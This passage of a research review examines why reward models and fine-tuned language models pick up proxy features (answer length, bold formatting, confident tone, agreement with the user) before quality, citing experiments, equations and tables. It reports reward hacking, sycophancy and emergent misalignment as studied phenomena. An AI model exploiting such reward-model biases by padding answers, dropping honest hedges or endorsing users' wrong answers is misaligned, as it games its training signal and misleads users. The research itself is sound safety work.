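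Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to explain the difference. They rescaled one feature slightly and calculated how much the shape of the learned function changed, ignoring its overall size. On their data, the kernel of a linear network has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue, so rescaling a feature can change the function's size but not its shape, and neither feature has an advantage. The kernel of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, has two such eigenfunctions. Rescaling a feature changes the mix of the two, and the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$.

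This condition makes it quite easy for a shortcut to win. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to $\mu$ of 1.28 and 1.04, so the less reliable feature wins once its amplitude is about 1.24 times the other's. A feature with a predictivity of 0.6 would need about five times the other's amplitude. But the theory gives only the direction of the bias. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so that difference could be tiny near the threshold.

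The theorem about linear networks is also limited because it assumes that examples within a class hardly differ from one another. Lim and colleagues consider this assumption risky because real clusters are spread out. Their linear networks did favour the shortcut when the clusters were noisy.

In images, a feature's size can make it more available. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and a standard classifier relied more on the larger shape's colour even when that colour was less reliable. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting.

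### Which measure of simplicity?

Experimenters set amplitude themselves, but predicting which proxy features fine-tuning will exploit first requires a quantity they can measure in features they did not design. Two studies came fairly close to providing one.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained a linear decoder to read colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, the same order as before training. In a separate test without images, networks favoured a linear feature that was right 80% of the time over one that was right 90% of the time but required an XOR,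 a rule that depends on whether inputs differ.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, scale, shape and orientation predicted the label equally well. All three architectures relied overwhelmingly on colour. One also picked up the other cues, in the order scale, shape, orientation. To estimate each cue's complexity, the researchers looked for the smallest network in one family that could memorise its labels. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The order of complexity exactly matches the order of preference, but with four cues that is only modest evidence. On photographs of faces, networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, yet none of the three accounted for their full accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues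 suspect the networks also used an unlabelled cue, and a list of candidate reward hacks could be incomplete in the same way.

These studies use "simple" in different senses:

| Measure | A feature is simple if | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | a boundary with few straight pieces separates the classes | Shah and colleagues |
| Frequency | its value changes slowly as the input changes | Rahaman and colleagues |
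| Description length | a short program or a small network can reproduce it | Scimeca and colleagues |
| Ease of extraction | a linear decoder can read it from an untrained network | Hermann and Lampinen |

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews these and several other definitions and finds no consensus, though Paren expects most of them to agree except on carefully constructed functions. Parity is one such function. Suppose the input is 20 random bits. One feature is whether a particular ten of them contain an odd number of ones. The other is whether a weighted sum of all 20 exceeds a threshold, where each weight is an arbitrary eight-bit number.

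Parity is much simpler than the weighted sum by description length but more complex by every other measure in the table. Specifying parity only requires naming its ten bits. There are 184,756 ways to choose them, so 18 bits of description are enough, compared with 160 for the weighted sum's weights alone. But parity needs many straight boundaries where the weighted sum needs one, and flipping any of the ten bits always flips the parity. A linear decoder trained on the raw bits does no better than chance, because no single bit correlates with the answer. Parity is also hard for networks to learn, and theorists have proved that it is hard for a broad class of learning algorithms. Something similar could happen with text, where "has an even number of words" is a much shorter rule than "sounds warm" but may be harder to learn.

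The practical versions of description length avoid this problem by measuring complexity through a network. A small network would struggle to memorise parity, so the method of Scimeca and colleagues would rate parity as complex. But "simple" then comes close to meaning "easy for this network to learn", which explains little by itself. Researchers can still make a real prediction by measuring each feature alone and then forecasting which one the network will rely on when both are present.

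Other measures describe a function that a network already computes. *Neural Redshift* (2024) evaluates networks with random weights on a grid of inputs and scores the functions they compute by frequency, polynomial order and compressibility. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) argues that description length is hard to quantify for neural networks, and instead uses the effective degree of a polynomial fitted to the network's predictions. Researchers can use such scores to track a network during training, but not to rank length and confidence by simplicity beforehand.

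### When a longer description pays for itself

None of this explains how much reliability a network will give up for simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose an exchange rate. Imagine sending someone the labels of a dataset when they already have the inputs. The message has two parts, a model and the corrections that the model still needs. Its expected length in bits is

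$$L(p) + N\,h(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of describing model $p$, $N$ is the number of examples and $h(p)$ is the average cost of encoding one label with the model's help. A learner that minimises this total leaves a simple feature for a complex one only when the saving on labels covers the longer description, which happens at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{simple}} - h_{\text{complex}}}$$

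Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and is right 75% of the time, while a task feature takes 1,100 bits and is right 95% of the time. Encoding a label takes 0.811 bits with the shortcut, 0.286 bits with the task feature and 1 bit with no model.

| Examples | No model | Shortcut | Task feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **100** | 131 | 1,129 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **861** | 1,386 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | **1,673** | **1,673** |
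| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,163 | **3,964** |

The shortcut becomes worth describing at about 265 examples, and the task feature overtakes it at about 2,000. If the shortcut were right 90% of the time, the task feature would overtake it at about 5,750 examples. The preferred feature therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the two features.

This helps explain the earlier experiments. When both features are perfect, the complex one saves no bits on the labels, so no amount of data can make up for the extra bits needed to describe it. In Shah and colleagues' noisy version, the linear feature determines the label for 90% of examples and is no better than chance on the rest. Switching to a slab saves a tenth of a bit per label, which may well add up to less than the extra bits needed to describe the slab. Hermann and Lampinen trained their networks on 256 examples, over which the more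 reliable XOR feature would have saved only about 65 bits.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on coloured digits, where a network had to say whether a digit was below five. They estimated each feature's description length by training networks with the other features shuffled and adding up the extra prediction error made before the network had seen enough examples to learn the feature. A feature that takes few examples to learn therefore has a short description length. In one setup, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour gave it 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more.

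In another setup, shape predicted the correct label 85% of the time. Colour helped only if a network had memorised 100 watermark patterns that showed how to interpret it. With enough data, the networks switched from shape to this fragile combination of colour and watermarks, so training on more examples made them less robust. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976.

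That forecast is impressive and has the form the prediction claim requires. But every estimate took many training runs, and the work covered only small networks on toy images. Real networks moved gradually between features near the predicted switch. The theory concerns separate networks trained to convergence on datasets of different sizes, so it doesn't directly predict the order in which one network picks up features during a single run.

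When training steps are limited, more data can even lower accuracy. Paren found this when training transformers, the architecture behind language models, on parity features, where adding distinct examples could slow learning. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the number of steps grew with the dataset. Plain fully connected networks, the kind that Marty and colleagues used, improved steadily with more data. The comparison is loose because Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

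### From fixed labels to fine-tuning

Reward model training is the part of fine-tuning most like these experiments, since it also learns from fixed labels. But preferences are noisy, so even a good feature saves few bits per label. Using the same made-up figures of 50 bits to describe length and 1,100 bits to describe quality, if length identifies the preferred answer 60% of the time and quality does so 70% of the time, quality overtakes length only at about 11,700 comparisons. A developer with a small preference dataset might get a reward model that scores length for this reason alone.

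The description lengths are the least certain part of that calculation, because most of the networks in these experiments started from random weights, while a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. Marty and colleagues point out that pretraining shortens the description of complex features before fine-tuning begins. How long the earlier training lasted may also matter, since Tsoy and Konstantinov found evidence on MNIST-CIFAR pairs that networks trained to a very small loss are harder to fine-tune on new tasks.

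Real proxy features also overlap. Marty and colleagues compare models that each use a separate set of features, but they acknowledge that a learner may blend features when several are partly predictive. A reward model could give some weight to length, confidence and correctness, without a single switch from one to another.

Less of this applies to the policy. It generates its own training data, so $N$ has no obvious counterpart. Availability would also need a different test, because a linear decoder can show that a network detects confidence in an answer it reads, but not how often the network writes confident answers.

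## Which features are easy for a model that is already pretrained?

A program to detect rudeness in raw text would need long lists of words, with exceptions for jokes and quotations. But a pretrained language model can represent rudeness as roughly a single direction in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Reward models and policies both start fine-tuning from a pretrained model, so a feature's complexity in raw text may be a poor guide to how easily fine-tuning can use it.

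*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed four such directions through the training of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. To find the direction for impoliteness, the researchers prompted the model to write impolitely and then politely, averaged the activations for each set of texts, and subtracted the polite average from the impolite one. Adding the result to the activations makes new text less polite. Usable directions appeared about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and those from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. Evil intent was fully established by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the order to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text, but they don't separate the two effects.

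Models also represent confidence and length as directions in their activations. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) extracts a direction for stated uncertainty from Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes raising and lowering a model's confidence ratings by injecting a vector partway through its layers. In reasoning models, *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds directions that control the length of the reasoning and are already set once the model has read the question. But a model can represent a feature easily without relying on it after fine-tuning.

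### Measuring extractability before fine-tuning

After BERT, an early pretrained language model, was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", since both contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of examples with this kind of overlap were labeled "entailment". Yet a separate classifier could read who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

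*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that two quantities explain such failures: a feature's extractability before fine-tuning and the evidence against the shortcut. This evidence is the share of training examples in which the shortcut appears without the target feature, which is the feature that determines the label.

They measured extractability by description length, much as Marty and colleagues later did for coloured digits. The method labels a set of examples by whether they have the feature, splits them into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_K$, and trains a classifier on the first $k$ blocks to predict the labels in the next one. With two equally common labels, the total cost in bits is

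$$\text{MDL} = |B_1| + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\ \sum_{i \in B_{k+1}} -\log_2 p_k(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p_k(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier trained on $k$ blocks gives to the correct label. MDL stands for minimum description length. Suppose a classifier guesses until it has trained on 80 examples and is then always right. The first 80 labels cost one bit each and the rest cost nothing, so the MDL is 80 bits. A feature that takes 640 examples to learn costs 640 bits. If the first is the shortcut and the second is the target, the target's relative extractability, MDL(shortcut)/MDL(target), is 0.125.

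Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned several models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 datasets that each paired a grammatical rule with a shortcut. In one dataset, the verb had to agree with its subject, and the grammatical sentences were also longer. The researchers then replaced between 0% and 50% of the training examples with counterexamples, and recorded the lowest share of counterexamples at which the model classified the test sentences almost perfectly.

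The more extractable the target was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract, models learned it even if the shortcut fitted the training data equally well. For RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more pretraining, the shortcut's MDL alone predicted almost as well as the ratio of the two features' MDLs (−0.73 against −0.74). Measuring only the shortcut would be convenient for reward models, because answers are much easier to label for length than for quality.

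Length was one of the shortcuts, and its extractability varied a lot with the type of sentence. In sentences like "I know what he recognized", where the verb's object has moved, length was the easiest shortcut to extract for all five models. In sentences that tested words like "ever", which need a negation, it was the hardest for four of the five. A developer therefore has to measure how extractable length is on the data that fine-tuning will use.

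This is still some of the best evidence for the prediction claim, because the measurement comes before the fine-tuning whose outcome it predicts. However, the probes updated all of the model's weights, so each was a small fine-tuning run on one feature. The sentences came from templates, and each dataset had one planted shortcut. Lovering and colleagues also did not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

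Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with reinforcement learning on GPT-2. The policy continued film reviews and earned reward for positive text if the prompt had a target feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. Except in counterexamples, a shortcut, such as the word "review" before the rating, was present in the prompt when the target was and absent when it wasn't. Again, targets that were harder to extract needed more counterexamples. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, the policy stopped following the shortcut only when counterexamples made up 1%, 5% and 50% of training prompts. In the hardest task, which involved counting spaces, it seems to have partly ignored the target and written negative text regardless.

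Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which the policy failed to learn a basic part of the task. More importantly for reward hacking, the shortcuts they studied were in the prompt, so the policy only had to notice them, not produce them.

### Representing a feature and preferring it

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how the amount of pretraining affects which features a model uses. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which had seen about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature both fitted the labels perfectly. For instance, the positive sentences might all have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the". To find out which feature each model had learned to use, they tested it on sentences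 with only one of the two.

Most models could learn the linguistic features when no surface feature competed with them, even after little pretraining. When a surface feature was available, only the public RoBERTa favoured the linguistic features with any consistency, and it still often chose the surface feature. More pretraining also made a preference for surface features easier to correct. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the linguistic rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the surface rule. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million never fully switched.

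Most models strongly preferred one surface feature, title case (capitalising each word), to the linguistic rules. They had little preference for another, sentence length, and mostly learned the linguistic rule instead, even without counterexamples. Word count is about as simple as a text feature can be by most of the measures discussed earlier, so this result fits poorly with the idea that models exploit length because it is simple. However, checking whether a sentence exceeds a few words is quite different from comparing a short answer with one three times as long.

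*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition that used the same tasks to evaluate language models trained on about as much text as a child encounters. Most of the models still preferred surface features, but ELC-BERT, which has a modified architecture, sometimes favoured linguistic features more than Llama 2 did. The preference therefore doesn't depend only on the amount of pretraining.

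### Narrow and general solutions

More recent work on emergent misalignment addresses the same question in current language models. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, or by learning to be harmful in general. The narrow solution requires an extra condition about when to be harmful, although it sounds simpler because it describes exactly what the examples contain. If the pretrained model already has a direction for harmfulness, a constant shift along it may be easier to learn than one that applies only to medicine.

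In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues induced general misalignment with very small changes to a 14-billion-parameter model. They added rank-1 adapters, which can change a layer's weights along only one direction, to just nine layers. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Soligo and colleagues later argued that general misalignment is easier to induce than the task-specific kind.

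*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 learning-rate schedules. If fine-tuning merely happens to settle on the general solution, some schedules might reach an equally low loss while leaving behaviour elsewhere intact. None did. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, but the tests covered one model and one domain, and a narrow solution could exist that no change of schedule would find.

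*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests why training might favour the general solution. It compares models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning. The average difference was enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning data, such as risky investments or baking. Removing this shift made the models worse on the fine-tuning data but better on other text. When all the fine-tuning examples have something in common, a constant shift towards it lowers the loss, and the data includes no other text on which the shift would raise the loss. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the data mostly removed the shift. A reward that favours longer answers to every prompt might well produce a similar constant shift, although these experiments did not use such a reward.

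Even a "general" effect of fine-tuning can be stronger on some prompts than on others. Li and colleagues measured how close 822 chat prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score how harmful its answers were. Closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Without fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The test is much more current than Lovering's, with models that included Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 and had up to 32 billion parameters.

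The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well the method predicts the answer to any single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts before correlating them, and reported the best layer for each model, though the pattern appeared in many layers. Distance predicts where a learned behaviour will spread, which is a different question from which of several behaviours a model will learn first.

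The study also found evidence against the idea that all these models share one direction for misalignment. Directions from models trained on bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Recasting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%, even though the content stayed the same. The "easy" general solution therefore depends on the format of the training data.

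Length can have a similar effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely an artefact of response lengths in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. So the fact that RoBERTa ignored sentence length is no reason to expect current models to ignore answer length.

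### Goals learned in sequence

An assistant usually goes through several stages of fine-tuning, so what is easy at one stage could depend on what an earlier stage rewarded. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with small agents that navigate mazes using images as input. Each agent earned a reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested the resulting 108 agents in mazes containing pairs of objects. Another 190 agents trained with distracting objects present.

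After training on one object, agents tended to seek objects of the same shape more than those of the same colour. After a second stage of training, they still valued features from the first stage somewhat, even if the second goal shared neither colour nor shape with the first. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

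To predict an agent's preferences, they built a simple model called latent policy gradients. It gives an object with features $\phi$ the value

$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $w$ is a short list of numbers that changes during training and $S$ is a fixed matrix that sets how fast each feature gains value and how much it spills over into others. The method simulates each stage by adjusting $w$ until the goal reaches a set value. If $w$ starts at zero, training on goal $\phi^{(g)}$ gives another object $\phi'$ this fraction of the goal's value:

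$$\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top}\phi^{(g)}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi^{(g)}\rVert^2}$$

With the fitted matrix, training on a red cross gives a black cross 69% of the red cross's value and gives a red ring 25%. If the second goal is then a black cross, it already has most of its value, so the agent has little left to learn about black.

In cross-validation, the method's average prediction error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for random guessing and 0.207 for a version that used only the last stage. But a version that used both goals and ignored their order had an error of 0.155. The order affects individual cases, such as when two goals share a feature, but accounts for little of the variation overall.

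The shape preference does not establish a general ranking either. In the fitted matrix, diamonds are weaker than red or blue. Scimeca and colleagues, like Hermann and Lampinen, found that image classifiers favoured colour over shape. If features as basic as colour and shape can change order between experiments, one model's ranking of length and confidence may not apply to another model.

These agents also differ from language models, since each is a network of 4.8 million parameters that started from random weights. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence of goals. They estimated $S$ from the behaviour of trained agents, so the method needs earlier runs before it can forecast a new one. It worked when they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict agents with two. For language models, the closest equivalent would be to fit such a model to past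 fine-tuning runs and use it to forecast the next.

### Measuring length, tone and confidence in advance

Lovering's method applies quite directly to reward models. A developer would take the checkpoint that will become the reward model and collect pairs of answers to the same prompts. They would then train the checkpoint to pick the longer answer and, in separate tasks, the warmer, the more confident and the correct one, balancing the other properties as far as possible. The number of bits each task takes measures that feature's extractability. The length differences should match those in the real preference data, since extractability varied so much between Lovering's datasets.

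The developer would also need to know how often each feature conflicts with the preferences. In Singhal and colleagues' datasets, the longer answer lost more than a third of the time, which is a lot of counterevidence by Lovering's standards. But Lovering's target features determined the label perfectly, while no feature of an answer fully determines whether people will prefer it. A reward model may therefore keep rewarding length despite many counterexamples.

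"Confidence" may also be too broad a label. *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* (2025) reports that assertiveness splits into two parts. If one part is easy to extract and the other is not, a single measure of confidence could miss the part the reward model will use.

The choice of probe also matters. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (*Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, 2025) trained small networks to predict properties of an answer from a model's activations on the prompt alone. Performance levelled off at about 16 hidden units for structural properties such as length, and at about 8 for behavioural ones, which included whether a multiple-choice answer would be correct. By this measure correctness is simpler than length, the reverse of what the ordering claim assumes. The comparison is rough, because the length probe had to estimate a number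 while the correctness probe only chose between two options. The probes also tested how a model anticipates its own answer, whereas a reward model has to judge an answer that already exists.

For a policy, the measurement has to concern what the model writes. One could push the activations a fixed distance along each feature's direction and measure how much longer, warmer or more confident the answers become, relative to the normal variation in that trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled their pushes to the typical size of the activations, which makes checkpoints comparable. But they chose the strength of the push separately for each trait, so their results don't rank the traits against each other. They also found that how often a model expressed a trait when prompted did not track how strongly the vector steered it. The size of the steering effect therefore can't substitute for propensity,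 which is how often the starting policy produces a pattern without any push.

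## Do reward models pick up length, format and confidence before quality?

A pretrained language model may already represent length, tone and confidence in a form that is easy to use. When developers turn it into a reward model, the preference data determines which of these features it learns to reward, and the loss determines how quickly. The loss is simple enough that one can work out the first steps of training by hand.

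### The first steps of training

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe the standard reward model as a language model with a new final layer. The language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of features $z$, and the final layer multiplies them by weights $\theta$ to give the score. Let $\Delta z$ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The preference loss for the pair is then $-\log\sigma(\theta\cdot\Delta z)$, and gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

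$$\sigma(-\theta\cdot\Delta z)\,\Delta z$$

The first factor is the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong choice, which is one half if the weights start at zero. From the first pair onwards, training therefore adjusts the weight of every feature that differs between the two answers, whether or not that feature influenced the annotator. Over a dataset, adjustments in opposite directions cancel, and the average first step is half the average of $\Delta z$. If chosen answers are even slightly longer on average, the weight on length rises at that first step.

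*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) summarises a proof by Moya and colleagues that preference training learns irrelevant features in two ways, "mean bias" and "correlation leakage". The average difference derived above appears to be mean bias. Correlation leakage presumably covers features that are learned because they tend to accompany something that matters, as length often accompanies a full explanation.

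Now suppose that in each pair one answer is longer and exactly one is correct. The longer answer wins 60% of the time and the correct one wins 75% of the time. Whether the winner is longer is independent of whether it is correct, so the longer answer is the correct one in 55% of pairs. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if the winner has feature $i$ and $-1$ if the loser does. With amplitudes $a_i$ and learned effects $c_i$, as in the two-feature linear model, gradient flow gives

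$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = a_i^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s_i\,\sigma(-c_L s_L - c_C s_C)\big]$$

where $L$ stands for length and $C$ for correctness. At the start the expectation is 0.1 for length and 0.25 for correctness, so if both were equally easy to extract, correctness would lead from the first step. Length leads only if its amplitude is more than about 1.6 times as large. The table gives it three times the amplitude, to represent correctness being hard to extract.

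| Time $t$ | Effect of length | Effect of correctness | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 75% |
| Limit | 0.41 | 1.10 | 75% |

Until about $t = 2$, the reward model scores the longer answer higher in every pair, including the 45% in which that answer is wrong. By the end, correctness counts for nearly three times as much as length, and the finished model alone would not show that it had learned length first. The effect of length does not fade, because in this example the longer answer wins more often than correctness alone would explain.

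Real reward models also respond to both length and quality. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on Anthropic's preference data, where the chosen answer was longer in 58% of pairs. The model scored the chosen answer higher in 80.1% of pairs where it was longer and 58.7% of pairs where it was shorter. A model that always favored the longer answer would have gotten 100% and 0%, so this one had learned a good deal besides length.

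### Format

Bold text and bulleted lists are even easier to detect than length. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers that contained a given format and removed only the format, producing 200 pairs for each one. A reward model that ignored format would score the formatted version higher about half the time. One open reward model, FsfairX, scored the formatted version higher in 95.5% of pairs for bold text, 68.5% for lists and only 15% for emojis. Emojis are presumably about as easy to detect as bold text, so ease of detection can't explain why the model rewarded bold text and penalised emojis.

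They then tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained bold text or lists. They added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred answer had the format, and trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on the resulting data.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
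|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest dose in the table is no more than about 500 pairs. So few were enough because the format is almost the only difference between the answers in the added pairs, so no other feature can reduce the loss, and nothing in the remaining data contradicts it. The format was therefore both perfectly predictive wherever it appeared and easy to extract, and the experiment can't show which of these explains why so few pairs were enough.

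With smaller amounts of injected data, lists produced the stronger bias, but at 0.70% bold text did. When Zhang and colleagues injected both in equal proportions, bold tended to dominate. A ranking of the two formats by ease of learning would have to specify how much of this data the reward model is trained on.

A win rate between otherwise identical answers shows how consistently a reward model favours a format, but even a tiny score bonus for that format could win every time. Setting style against correctness is a better test of how large the bonus is. The benchmark RM-Bench rewrites each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. On this benchmark, Wang and colleagues' reward model, built on Gemma 2 9B, picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the wrong answer had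 the richer style.

The results by subject only partly fit the worked example, which suggests that style should matter less the better a model recognises correct answers. On harmful requests that a model should refuse, the reward model scored 98.6% with matched styles and 96.9% when style favoured the wrong answer. But the same change in style lowered accuracy less on code (from 52.2% to 29.1%) than in mathematics (from 60.6% to 21.4%) or ordinary chat (from 73.2% to 29.9%), although the model was weakest on code, where it was barely better than chance with matched styles.

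### Length in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such biases survive in five finished reward models. Four were at or near the top of a standard leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a much smaller kind of language model.

To test length, they used school mathematics problems, because padding a solution need not change whether it is right. Each problem had a wrong answer, a short correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480. A reward model unaffected by padding would score the short and padded answers above the wrong one equally often. The table also includes their results for hedging and for agreement with a mistaken user.

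| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Agrees with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |

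DeBERTa is the clearest case of a reward model that learned length without learning quality. It strongly favoured padding but could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length. The four newer models penalised padding, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer. Fein and colleagues attribute this penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

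Even so, the newer models tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark. Their rank correlation between reward and length ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of that correlation may exist because the longer answers were better, since the benchmark doesn't hold content fixed. "Length bias" can therefore have opposite signs in the same reward model depending on the test, so it is hard to say when the model acquired it.

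### Confidence

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. A sensible reward model would score a correct answer slightly lower when it is hedged, and a wrong answer higher. But in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the direct version of a wrong answer won more often than the hedged one. The strength of this bias varied a lot. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher in only 0.7% of cases, compared with 26.7% for DeBERTa. Across all five models, hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

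This preference usually depended little on whether the reward model could recognise the correct answer. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.8% of the time on questions it got right and 98.7% of the time on questions it got wrong. One exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with tempting wrong answers. It preferred the direct version only 23.5% of the time on questions it got wrong.

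Leng and colleagues (2025) attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and found that reward models are commonly biased against expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues built on this work with a similar test that used the ratings "low", "medium" and "high". A well-calibrated reward model should score "high" best on questions it gets right and "low" best on the others. The rank correlation between the best-scoring rating and whether the model was right was at most 0.35, and it was essentially zero for DeBERTa.

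Stated confidence is a good candidate for an early exploit, because all five models favour it and a policy can remove a hedge by deleting a few words. But the tests used fixed template phrases, so it is less clear how strongly reward models penalise the subtler hedging in ordinary answers.

### Agreement with the user

Detecting sycophancy requires comparing the answer with what the user believes, so sycophancy is more complex than hedging by most measures. Fein and colleagues tested for it by adding a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model got right without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the models endorsed it between 24% and 63% of the time, as the table above shows.

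*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that human preference data favours answers that agree with the user, and that preference models often score such answers above correct ones. AI annotators can have the same problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward model that adds up scores on a list of named qualities, so its weights are easy to read. When the model learned from preferences that Gemma expressed while following Claude's constitution, sycophancy got a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The labels are the obvious source, but the weight could also reflect some other quality that sycophantic answers share.

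### Which biases a simple correction removes

Fein and colleagues sorted these failures by whether they could remove them with one linear operation. For each bias, they found a direction $p$ of length one in the reward model's final-layer activations, using the same subtraction of averages that gave Moskvoretskii and colleagues their direction for impoliteness. They then removed it from every activation $h$ before the model computed its score:

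$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

The correction reduced length, uncertainty and answer-position biases, which the paper calls "low-complexity", in many of the models. With it, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored padded correct answers above wrong ones 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. The average penalty for hedging almost disappeared. Applying all three corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

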